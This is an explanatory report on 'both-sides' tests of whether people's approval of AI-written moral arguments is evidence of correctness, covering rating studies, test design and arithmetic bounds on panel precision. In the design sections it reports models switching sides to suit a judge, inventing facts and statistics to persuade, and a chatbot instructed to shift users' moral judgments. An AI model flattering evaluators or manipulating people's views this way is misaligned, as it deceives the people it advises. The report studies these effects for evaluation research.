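# Both-sides persuasion tests for ratings of AI moral arguments

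## Why approval ratings of AI moral advice need a check

A both-sides persuasion test checks whether people's approval of an AI system's moral argument is any evidence that its conclusion is right. The arguments come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent answers. Users ask them moral questions, among others, such as what someone owes a friend, a parent or an employer. Developers and researchers often judge the answers by asking people to rate them.

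An examiner can check arithmetic answers against an answer key instead of relying on ratings, but moral questions have no agreed key. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that a medical ethicist trained on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each case, the ethicist weighed four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and named the right response. Because MedEthEx needed one definitive response per case, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Medical ethicists do disagree, about particular cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, a survey of roughly 1,000 US workers, found that they also disagreed strongly on questions such as whether abortion is immoral.

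Rating-based validation means using people's or models' approval of an AI's answers as evidence that the answers are good. The method is in current use. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 52 annotators gave 549 ratings to 299 model responses on a five-point rubric. Their ratings averaged 4.01, compared with 3.75 from a language model acting as an automatic judge, and the paper used the human ratings as the standard for deciding whether that judge could be trusted. However, a rater may give a moral argument a high mark because it is well made, whatever its conclusion.

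Ratings look like the right kind of evidence because of the philosophical idea of reflective endorsement, meaning what a person would accept after informed and careful reflection. On one family of views about ethics, people ought to value whatever better-informed and more careful versions of themselves would value. If so, moral advice is good when the person would still accept it after such reflection, and no outside answer key is needed. *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay on how far one reasoner can trust another, gives a precise version of this idea for beliefs. Alice endorses Bob's probabilities if she expects to adopt them once she learns them. That is, given that Bob's probability for some claim lies between *a* and *b*, Alice's does too. The essay treats the legitimacy of the reasoning as a separate question and expresses doubt that any simple theory will capture it. This matters for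 moral advice because someone persuaded by a one-sided case has changed their mind without reflecting well.

Nobody can carry out ideal reflection, so a panel of raters serves as a practical substitute. The raters read a reasoned answer, take in considerations they may not have thought of, and report whether they accept it. With enough raters, individual quirks average out. Settling disagreements by reflection also has some popular support, as respondents in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* generally favoured letting society decide policies that way. But a paid rater who spends a minute or two on a dilemma falls far short of ideal reflection, and averaging doesn't remove errors that all the raters share, such as a tendency to favour confident prose.

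### Three studies that asked people to rate AI moral reasoning

An early study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), compared moral explanations by GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, with explanations by students. US adults rated ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an action was or was not wrong. The actions ranged from robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. In each pair, GPT-4 wrote one passage and an undergraduate on a philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers chose the best student passages from a pool of 68 students. The abstract gives 299 participants, but the analysis covers the 286 who remained after exclusions. Participants were not told while rating that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it.

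For each pair of passages, participants answered ten questions by choosing one passage, the other, or neither. The questions included which response they agreed with more and which responder was more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent, fair or compassionate. A score of −10 on a question meant a participant always chose GPT-4, and +10 meant they always chose the student. The mean was −2.96 for intelligence, −2.10 for agreement and −1.54 for trustworthiness, and there was no difference on compassion. The agreement score means that, out of every ten pairs, participants chose GPT-4 about two more times than they chose the student.

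Agreement is the rating closest to a judgment of whether a passage was right, but it is a crude measure. In the article's example pair, on the gunpoint robbery, the student and GPT-4 both conclude that the act was wrong, so anyone who preferred one passage must have been responding to the reasons or the writing. GPT-4's passages were also somewhat longer, averaging 405 characters against 324, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the whole preference to style. Aharoni and colleagues themselves took their result as a warning that language models might be convincing "bullshit" artists in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, persuading with no regard for truth, and that people might act on poor moral advice as a result.

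Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with a more demanding opponent, Kwame Anthony Appiah. Appiah is a philosopher at New York University who writes The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The researchers asked directly about moral correctness this time, and participants rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's on that as well as on trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The researchers also found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could account for part of its lead.

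The value of such a verdict depends on who gives it and how. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that ethical dilemmas typically lack straightforward right and wrong answers, and that online raters reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about at length. He saw no reason to treat the average of their casual judgments as more reliable than Appiah's judgment. Appiah's reputation doesn't prove his answers right either. Still, the objection makes clear that the ratings measured the first impression a piece of advice made on people with no stake in the dilemma.

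The most careful of these comparisons, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), included raters with more training. It used 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4's release. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that the two sets of advice would read alike. The raters were 100 people from the online platform Prolific, 69 Wharton MBA students, and a panel of 18 academics and clergy, of whom 17 responded. None knew which advice came from GPT-4.

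Raters judged the advice on its usefulness. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that some raters imagined they had sent in the dilemma themselves and scored how useful the advice would be to them, from one to seven, while others saw both pieces of advice and picked one. The scores for GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ detectably. Raters who picked between the two chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Most of that lead came from lay raters, who chose GPT-4 in 59.6% of cases. Experts chose it in 55.5% of cases and MBA students in 51.3%, and neither figure differs reliably from an even split. Only 11 experts made the direct choice, too few to show whether people with training in ethics judge differently.

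A second experiment with 642 lay participants produced a similar result when participants did not know the sources, 53.7% for GPT-4. This fell to 46.8% for the same text when the researchers labelled the sources. Some ratings may also involve little reflection. In both studies, Meincke and colleagues discarded only answers given within 20 seconds of the dilemma appearing, and in the first study that rule alone removed 46 of the MBA students' responses.

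None of the three teams had anyone rate the same model arguing for the opposite advice. Suppose a reader asks whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair, and GPT-4o recommends telling her and earns high marks for moral correctness. To interpret those marks, we would need to know how the same raters would have marked an equally polished GPT-4o case for keeping quiet. If they would have marked it about as highly, the marks reflect the writing and don't help settle whether to tell the friend.

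Comparing a model's advice with a human columnist's doesn't show whether raters prefer the recommendation itself or the way it is delivered. When both recommend the same course, a preference for the model must come from something other than the recommendation. When they recommend different courses, the recommendation and the author both change, so we can't tell which one affected the ratings. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the style, but they didn't remove it, and they acknowledge that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together. Terwiesch said in Scientific American that someone with the skill to persuade can also persuade you that their ethical advice is good.

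Another reason to show raters the opposite argument is that a model's choice of side may be somewhat arbitrary. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which language models favoured inaction more strongly than people do and showed a systematic yes–no bias that human respondents lacked. A panel that sees only the side the model took cannot notice such a bias. Maier, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that higher ratings for AI advice do not show that the advice is sounder.

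### Judged correctness, persuasiveness and attitude change

The three studies asked about agreement, moral correctness, trustworthiness and usefulness, which are not interchangeable. Trustworthiness concerns the adviser. A reader can find advice useful because it lays out the considerations well, but still think it reaches the wrong conclusion. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people separately whether they agreed with a yes-or-no moral judgment and with its justification, and scored half a point for accepting only one. A participant who accepted every judgment and rejected every justification would therefore get the same average as one who did the reverse.

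Three quantities matter most when interpreting ratings. Judged correctness is how right raters say a conclusion or piece of advice is. Persuasiveness is an argument's power to move people towards its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. Attitude change is the measured shift in a person's judgment after reading an argument or talking with a model. Researchers can't observe persuasiveness directly, so they estimate it by asking people how convincing they found the argument or by measuring attitude change.

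Judging an argument correct is different from being moved by it. Suppose someone who has always thought it wrong to lie to a dying relative reads an argument for that view. They may rate it as correct even if it is weak, without changing their attitude at all. Another reader, who thought such a lie was obviously permissible, may become less sure after reading the same argument but still reject its conclusion and give it a low rating for correctness.

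Experiments also show that an argument can raise ratings of moral advice without detectably changing the advice's influence. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would kill him but stop a runaway trolley and save five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. When the advice came from ChatGPT with an argument, 70% of those advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of those advised not to. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The argument made no detectable difference to how far the advice swayed people. Yet among those who followed ChatGPT's advice, the mean plausibility rating on a scale from 0 to 6 was 4.31 with the argument and 3.49 without it.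 Anyone who used these ratings to estimate influence would have wrongly concluded that the argument made the advice more persuasive. The ratings also depended on the stated source. People who followed the same advice with an argument gave it a mean rating of only 3.79 when they believed it came from an unnamed moral adviser.

A chatbot can also shift people's attitudes without seeming especially convincing to them. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and others with a neutral chatbot. The first chatbot argued for leniency when a rating began above the midpoint, and the average of these ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98. It argued for strictness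 when a rating began below the midpoint, and the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44. Both shifts were still there two weeks later, yet the participants rated the two chatbots about equally convincing.

The sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the stricter direction. The chatbot also pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, or in a random direction if they had started exactly at the midpoint. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer twice, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses exclude this drift as the explanation. If the finding holds, asking people how convincing an argument was can completely miss its effect on their judgment. The finding also shows that attitudes can change without changing the verdict, because the average rating after the lenient conversations was still well on the immoral side of the scale.

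In a both-sides test, a language model writes two arguments for incompatible conclusions on the same dilemma. Each argument has an assigned side, which is the conclusion the model is told to argue for, regardless of what it would have answered unprompted. Raters then judge each argument, and the researchers count a rating above a threshold fixed in advance as approval. Comparing the results shows whether approval depends on the conclusion or whether raters approve of whichever side the model defends.

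If raters approve of both arguments, their approval gives no reason to prefer one conclusion to the other, and a high rating for the model's usual answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. Whether the raters made a mistake depends on what they took the question to mean, since two arguments can both be reasonable but two incompatible conclusions cannot both be correct. If raters approve of neither argument, they may be hard to please, the arguments may be poor, or people may decline to commit themselves on that dilemma. If they approve of only one, the reason may be that its conclusion is true, but it may equally be that the raters already held that opinion or that the model wrote a better argument for the side it was more used to defending.

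## How a both-sides test is run

Suppose a nurse notices that a colleague has given a patient the same tablet twice. The patient is unharmed, but the colleague is badly shaken and asks the nurse to tell nobody, and she promises. The hospital requires staff to report every medication error by the end of the shift, and the colleague has made it clear that he won't report this one, so the nurse must either report it or keep her promise. Running a both-sides test on this dilemma involves five decisions, each of which can change the result. Researchers have to decide how to word two incompatible conclusions, how to get a model to argue for each, who reads which argument, what to ask the raters, and what counts as approval.

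### Choosing dilemmas and conclusions

A suitable dilemma has two courses of action and no acceptable third option. If the nurse could persuade her colleague to own up, both arguments might recommend that, and raters could approve both without contradicting themselves. His refusal and the end-of-shift deadline rule that out.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, automated this check while preparing dilemmas from classic novels to train a language model. A larger model translated each dilemma into logical statements for a premise *P*, which describes the situation, and two duties, *D*₁ and *D*₂. A program then checked that *P* was consistent with each duty alone but not with both together. Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed. In the nurse's case, *P* covers the error, the promise and the colleague's refusal. *D*₁ is the duty to report by the end of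 the shift and *D*₂ is the duty to keep the promise, and she can meet either one but not both.

The program checked only the translation, so a person still needs to read the story for compromises that the translation left out. The logical statements also could not express that one duty outweighs another, for example that preventing serious harm matters more than keeping a promise. Passing the check shows that the nurse's duties conflict, but not how she should resolve the conflict, which the raters have to judge.

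The conclusions also need careful wording. "The nurse may report the error" and "the nurse may keep quiet" can both be true, so a rater can consistently approve both arguments. "The nurse ought to report the error" and "the nurse ought not to report the error" can't both be true, if each means what she ought to do all things considered. But both are false if she is free to do either, and a rater who rejects both arguments may simply think that she is.

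Researchers also have to decide how contested the dilemmas should be. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had language models debate 131 disputes between people, chosen because human annotators had disagreed strongly about who was in the wrong. Such dilemmas are easy to find. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged which action was preferable in 100 everyday dilemmas, and each pair agreed only 65–69% of the time. They agreed almost perfectly on what would be best for the person described, so their disagreement was mostly about what was right overall.

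If a test uses only contested dilemmas and raters approve both sides every time, they might be responding sensibly to hard cases, or they might approve anything that reads well. Clear cases, such as a nurse who promised to keep quiet about a colleague stealing patients' painkillers, help to separate these explanations. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) used a dataset with both kinds, 680 highly ambiguous scenarios and 687 with little ambiguity, each offering two actions. It also worded each scenario in six equivalent ways, because a model's answer can depend on the phrasing.

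### Writing the two arguments

The same model writes both arguments, from instructions that differ only in the assigned side. For the nurse, the model might be told to write about 200 words of advice arguing that she ought (or ought not) to report the error. It would also be told to give the best reasons available, invent no facts and not concede the point. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, gave similar instructions to language models debating subjective questions. They limited each turn to about 200 words, told the models to use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric, and forbade them to abandon their side.

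The instructions should not describe the raters or let the model choose its side. When Carro and colleagues let models choose a side and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view, the models often switched to the side that would suit the judge. They rarely switched when they were given no information about the judge.

The two arguments for the nurse might run as follows, in shortened form. The case for reporting:

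> The nurse ought to report the error. The double dose did no harm this time, but the same mistake could injure the next patient, and the hospital can't fix a confusing chart or an overstretched rota if nobody mentions it. Her promise was kind, but she had no right to put other people's safety at risk to keep it. She should tell her colleague first and then speak up for him.

The case for keeping quiet:

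> The nurse should not report the error. The patient is well, and a colleague this shaken will check every dose, whereas a formal report could affect him for years. Reporting rules matter, but they work only if staff can admit mistakes to each other, and if she broke her promise, staff on the ward would learn to hide them. She should help him double-check his next rounds.

Both sketches are 64 words long, and both have a conclusion, an appeal to consequences, a reply to the other side and a practical suggestion. They need to match because readers and automatic judges respond to many features of a text besides its conclusion. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it favoured longer answers, so they subtracted a penalty for length. Formatting should match too, so that a bulleted list on one side is not compared with plain paragraphs on the other.

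The two arguments need to match in content too. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues report in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments, that justifications persuaded people more when they refuted the alternative than when they only supported the chosen option. The pair would be lopsided if the case for reporting answered the point about the promise but the case for silence ignored patient safety. Invented evidence is a more serious problem. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested four styles of instruction for arguments of about 250 words. The arguments were most persuasive overall when the instructions allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources. A made-up figure on hospital deaths could therefore lead people to approve of the nurse reporting the error, whatever the merits of the case.

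### Deciding who reads which argument

In the cleanest design, researchers randomly give half the raters the case for reporting and the other half the case for keeping quiet. Raters never see the opposing argument, so they can't compare the two or work out that the study is testing for contradictions. This is also closer to ordinary use, since a person who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets one answer. According to Noels and colleagues, most experiments on persuasion by language models show each participant only one type of message, for similar reasons.

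Showing each rater only one side of a dilemma requires more raters, and one group may happen to be more generous than the other. The result also describes the panel rather than individual raters, because no one sees both arguments about the same dilemma. To use raters efficiently, researchers can give each person one side of many different dilemmas. Someone who reads the case for reporting a medication error might also read the case for keeping a promise in another dilemma.

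If the same rater judges both arguments, researchers can see whether that person approves arguments for incompatible conclusions. It also matters less that some people give higher marks than others, because each rater's two marks are compared with each other. But the first argument can affect the rating of the second. A rater who has just approved the case for reporting may mark down the case for silence to stay consistent, or may guess the purpose of the study and answer accordingly. Researchers can reduce both problems by placing other dilemmas between the two arguments and showing each order to half the raters. They can also analyse everyone's first rating on its own to get the comparison between different raters.

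In joint rating, raters see both arguments together. This gives them more information, though it may not help them choose correctly. For example, a reader of the case for silence might not think of the danger to the next patient until they read the other argument. Joint rating also changes what a rating means, because an argument may get a high rating only because it looks better than the other one. Researchers need to collect a separate rating for each argument, because raters who can only pick the better one, as in some of the comparisons between GPT-4 and Appiah, cannot approve both.

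The order of the arguments also matters, at least when models are the judges. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave two model judges 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, each pair in both orders. When human raters had found the two arguments about equally good, the smaller model changed its preference with the order in 35% of pairs, and the larger one in 17%. When humans had strongly preferred one argument, the smaller model still changed its preference in 23% of pairs, and the larger one in 3%. Carro and colleagues found that their model judge tended to favour the debater who spoke second, in debates where that debater could reply to the first. People may be less sensitive to order than these models, but showing each order to half the raters takes little effort.

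Some studies choose the argument according to what the participant already thinks. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used two AI-written counterarguments for each of two trolley dilemmas, one against each possible answer. Participants judged each dilemma before and after reading the counterargument to their answer, and learned at the end that there were no correct answers. This design shows how often people give up their first answer when challenged. However, nobody read a case for their own view, and the experimenter reminded participants of their first answer before showing the counterargument, which could have made them more reluctant to change it. Random assignment is better for a both-sides test because each argument will be read both by people who already favour reporting and by people who don't.

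Raters should also have the same information about where the two arguments came from, and the safest course is to give both the same label or none. Labels may have little effect on attitude change. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, and neither attitude change nor judged accuracy differed significantly among messages labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written, and unlabelled. But Meincke and colleagues found that people chose GPT-4's ethical advice less often once they knew the sources.

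### Asking the question and setting the threshold

A rating form for the nurse dilemma could have four questions:

| Stage | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | What ought the nurse to do? | 1 (certainly keep quiet) to 7 (certainly report) |
| After reading | Is this advice correct? | 1 (certainly not) to 7 (certainly) |
| After reading | Whether or not you agree with it, how well argued is this advice? | 1 (very badly) to 7 (very well) |
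| After reading | What ought the nurse to do? | 1 (certainly keep quiet) to 7 (certainly report) |

The test should measure approval with the correctness question, because high ratings for both arguments would then conflict. But people can answer that question from their existing opinion and barely consider the argument. For example, someone who thinks promises are sacred may reject the case for reporting after reading one sentence.

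A test can ask raters how well argued the advice is. This question directs their attention to the reasoning and lets them give credit to an argument they disagree with. But both arguments can be well made, so the answers are mainly useful for checking whether one was much better written than the other.

Many questionnaires don't separate the two questions. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), a study of replies to posts sceptical of vaccines, measured how effective the replies seemed with eight items, four on impact, such as "convincing" and "persuasive", and four on content, such as "logical" and "true to life". The researchers averaged all eight into one score. That may suit a study of effective messages, but in a both-sides test it would mix persuasiveness with something closer to truth. Answers to the eight items were also closely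 correlated, which suggests that people may form one general impression of a message unless the questions make them judge its parts separately.

Comparing people's answers before and after they read an argument measures attitude change. Noels and colleagues point out that even a high rating for persuasiveness doesn't confirm such a change. Anthropic used this method on 28 policy topics, each with a supporting and an opposing claim. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated their support again. To see how far ratings moved for reasons other than persuasion, such as inattention, the researchers also showed people arguments against indisputable facts, including the freezing point of water. Those arguments produced almost no change.

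The before-and-after method has biases of its own. Most of Anthropic's participants either didn't move or moved one point towards the claim, and the company suggested that people might have stayed close to their first answer because they had already committed to it. It also warned that some might report a shift because they thought the researchers expected one. A reader who already gave reporting a 7 also has little room to move further towards it after reading an argument for reporting.

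Another group of raters who read no argument can provide a baseline, so that no one has to answer the same question twice. Noels and colleagues describe a propaganda experiment in which about 24% of people who read no article agreed with its main claim, compared with 47% of those who read a human-written version. Suppose 70% of people who read only the nurse's dilemma think she should report the error. If 72% of raters then approve the case for reporting, the argument may have changed very few minds. If 60% of a different group approve the case for silence, that argument has probably persuaded many people who would otherwise have rejected its conclusion.

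Finally, researchers have to decide which ratings count as approval. They might count a correctness rating of 5 or more as one rater's approval, and say that the panel approves an argument when more than half its members do. Suppose 20 people rate each argument. If 14 give the case for reporting at least 5, and 12 do the same for the case for silence, the panel has approved both. But if only eight of those 14 and six of those 12 gave a rating of 6 or higher, the panel would have approved neither with a threshold of 6. Researchers have to set the rule before they see the ratings, because otherwise they could pick the threshold that gives the more interesting result. If a developer already treats a particular score as good enough when validating a model's moral answers, the test should use that score.

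### When the model argues better for one side

A gap in ratings is hard to interpret if the model argues one side more strongly than the other. Suppose it writes a firm case for reporting, but its case for silence begins by urging the nurse to reconsider and then lists a few weak reasons. Raters who approve only the case for reporting will seem to have recognised the better conclusion, but they may just be responding to how well it was argued.

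Outright refusal is the easiest version of this problem to detect. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed ten language models to persuade a simulated person of claims on 600 topics. Automatic graders classified each reply as an attempt to persuade, a refusal, or neither. Every model tried to persuade every time on harmless facts and opinions, and only the Claude models refused some requests on controversial subjects. Newer models can also refuse, as GPT-5.2 did when researchers asked it to promote conspiracy theories. In the nurse's case, a model might argue for reporting a medical error but refuse to argue for concealing it.

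When a model refuses to argue one side of a dilemma, there is no argument to rate for that side, but dropping the dilemma without reporting it creates another bias. Models are more likely to refuse when one side seems plainly wrong, so the remaining dilemmas tend to be those with two respectable sides, where raters are probably more willing to approve both arguments. A report of the test should therefore state how many dilemmas were dropped and which side the model refused to argue in each.

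Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method that transfers easily to moral arguments. The company gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on political topics, with each pair written from opposing perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies for even-handedness (similar depth, engagement and evidence on both sides), for caveats and opposing views, and for refusals. Three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score for even-handedness.

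On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, so models given the same mirrored instructions can differ considerably in balance. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies. A both-sides test can still work if such caveats appear equally in both arguments, but not if only one argument has them. Anthropic used one of its own models to grade its models against competitors, which is a reason for caution, although GPT-5 agreed with that grader on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

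Carro and colleagues tested whether models argue worse against their own views on subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their own answers to 300 questions, repeating and rephrasing each one, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then argued for and against those answers in two formats. In a debate, two models defended opposite answers before a judge. In a consultancy, one model argued for a single answer and the judge could question it. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged both formats.

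All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view on the same question, it generally chose those against that model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that this may resemble human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer and more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI.

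The judge's own opinions could explain why the better-rated arguments lost. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same answer in 78% of repeated consultancies on a question and in about 85% of repeated debates, even though the models and their arguments changed. Carro and colleagues concluded that its prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. If it shared the other models' opinions on most questions, the side they believed would usually win, even when the other side was argued well. Some questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have, also had one side that anyone would struggle to defend.

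The study had no human judges, so it doesn't show how people would rate such arguments. It does show that researchers can't assume a model's arguments against its own view will be the weaker ones, or correct for unequal effort by adding a few points to one side. They have to inspect the arguments. Before any rater sees a pair, they can do the following:

- Ask the model for its own answer several times without assigning a side. Across the whole set of dilemmas, they can then see whether ratings favour the side the model already preferred.
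- Classify every output as a real attempt, a refusal or an evasion.
- Compare the length, number of reasons, evidence and caveats in the two arguments, and generate both again if they differ noticeably.
- Produce several arguments for each side, preferably with models that have different views, so that one poor draft doesn't decide the result.
- Show each argument to people who hold that view and ask whether it makes their case fairly. Anthropic sets a similar standard for Claude, which should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

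Checking the arguments' overall quality is also useful. For *The Moral Debater* (2022), which tested a system that assembled moral arguments for and against ten topics, two of the researchers did this before the main study. A language model can do part of this check. When humans strongly preferred one argument and the model chose the same argument whichever came first, the models tested by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues agreed with the humans 93–95% of the time. When humans had only a slight preference, the figure was 55–57%, little better than guessing. A model could therefore detect a large difference in quality between two arguments but would miss small ones.

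Researchers should use these checks to make sure that the model tried equally hard on both sides, and then accept any remaining difference in the strength of the reasons. If they rewrote the case for silence until it scored as well as the case for reporting, they would guarantee the result they were testing for. The nurse's promise may be harder to defend than the hospital's safety rule, and raters who noticed this would be showing good judgment.

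## What the results prove without an answer key

Even without knowing which conclusions are correct, researchers can use the ratings to set limits on how well a panel's approval picks out correct conclusions. If a panel approves both the case for reporting the medication error and the case for keeping quiet, at least one of those approvals is mistaken, even if nobody can say which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied the same reasoning to other areas where correct answers are unavailable. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, they tested AI systems against rules that any correct set of answers must satisfy. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If a system breaks such a rule, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

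Counting such conflicts gives a minimum number of errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found 60 groups of identical items with conflicting labels in a test set of 11,545 items. It counted the less common labels in each group, for a total of 61. Any program that always gives the same answer to the same item must therefore disagree with at least 61 labels, whichever labels are right. The formulas below, derived for this report and not previously published, extend this counting to argument pairs using only simple arithmetic.

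### Limits from the overall approval rate

Suppose exactly one side of each dilemma is correct. Let *p* be the share of correct-side arguments that raters approve, and *q* the share of incorrect-side arguments they approve. Without an answer key, we can't measure *p* or *q* separately, but we can measure their sum. Each dilemma contributes one argument of each kind, so *S* = *p* + *q* is the average number of approved arguments per dilemma.

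Precision is the share of approved arguments whose conclusion is correct:

precision = *p* / (*p* + *q*) = *p* / *S*

Since *p* cannot be more than 1, precision cannot be more than 1/*S*. Since *q* cannot be more than 1 either, *p* must be at least *S* − 1, and precision must be at least (*S* − 1)/*S*. These limits are informative only if *S* is above 1, that is, if raters approved more than half of the arguments. If *S* is 1 or less, it is possible that all of the approved arguments are correct or that none of them are.

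Discrimination is the approval rate for correct sides, *p*, minus the approval rate for incorrect sides, *q*. Since *p* + *q* = *S*, discrimination equals 2*p* − *S*, which cannot exceed 2 − *S* because *p* is at most 1.

For example, suppose raters approve 90% of the 200 arguments on 100 dilemmas. That makes 180 approvals, so *S* is 1.8. Only 100 of the arguments support correct conclusions, so at least 80 of the approvals went to incorrect ones. Precision is therefore at most 100/180, or 56%, and discrimination is at most 20 percentage points. If raters instead approved all 100 incorrect arguments and only 80 correct ones, precision would be 44%. A panel that approved arguments at random would have a precision of about 50%.

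These limits depend on having both sides of every dilemma. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows how little can be learned from a judge's totals without both sides. If a judge labels four of ten items "a" and six "b", any number of the labels in each group could be right, from none to all. That leaves 35 possible results, ranging from no correct labels to ten. In a both-sides test with ten arguments, researchers know in advance that five support correct conclusions, so if a judge approves nine of the ten, at least four approvals must be wrong.

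### Sharper limits from paired results

The overall approval rate doesn't show which arguments raters approved together. Suppose a panel approves 60% of all arguments, so *S* is 1.2 and precision can be at most 1/*S*, or 83%. A fairly good judge could produce this approval rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. On argument pairs, that judge would also have an *S* of 1.2, and its precision would be 75%. But a panel could reach the same overall rate by approving both arguments on 60% of the dilemmas and neither on the rest. It would then approve an incorrect argument every time it approved a correct one, so its precision would be exactly 50%.

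To tell these cases apart, researchers can sort the dilemmas by how many of their arguments won approval. Let *b*₂ be the share with two approved arguments (the both-approved rate), *b*₁ the share with one, and *b*₀ the share with none. The average number of approved arguments per dilemma, *S*, is then *b*₁ + 2*b*₂. Each both-approved dilemma adds one correct and one incorrect approval. Each dilemma with one approved argument adds a single approval, which could be either. If all of those single approvals are correct, precision reaches its maximum:

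precision ≤ (*b*₁ + *b*₂) / (*b*₁ + 2*b*₂)

If the approved argument is wrong in every dilemma with exactly one approval, precision falls to *b*₂/(*b*₁ + 2*b*₂). Discrimination can't exceed *b*₁, because dilemmas with two approved arguments or none add equally to *p* and *q*.

Suppose the panel approves both arguments on 50 of 100 dilemmas, one on 20, and neither on 30. That makes 100 + 20 = 120 approvals, of which at most 50 + 20 = 70 can be correct. Precision is therefore at most 58%, and discrimination at most 20 points. The overall approval rate alone would give limits of 83% and 80 points. Those limits are much looser because they allow for the panel approving all 100 correct arguments, which is impossible when it rejected both sides of 30 dilemmas. If every dilemma has at least one approved argument, the two methods give the same limits.

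*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a similar advantage of question-by-question results. Suppose two judges each compare 20 pairs of answers, and each prefers the first answer ten times and declares a tie ten times. Their identical totals give no sign of a problem. But if the judges never reached the same verdict on the same pair, they can't both be accurate.

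Group averages also don't show how many individual raters would change their judgment. Demaree-Cotton (2014), *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, treats inconsistent moral judgments as evidence of error even though nobody knows the moral truth. In one example experiment, 90% of one group call an action right, but only 20% of a second group do so after reading the same story in different words. Demaree-Cotton infers that 70% of people would have judged differently if they had read the other version. That assumes nobody would have switched in the opposite direction. The same figures would be possible if 90% had switched. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that experiments with separate groups cannot accurately show how large such effects are, and they gave the same people both versions.

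If the approval rates in the nurse's dilemma (14 of 20 and 12 of 20) are typical, between 30% and 60% of people would approve both arguments. The panel's own verdicts don't have this gap, so the limits above still apply to them.

Demaree-Cotton also points out that occasional inconsistency doesn't make a way of judging unreliable. Across the experiments that found an effect, on average about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same, which she thought might be reliable enough. Similarly, if the panel approves the arguments for both sides of one dilemma in a hundred, it must have made a mistake, but its other ratings keep most of their value.

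### Why the limits cannot show which way raters lean

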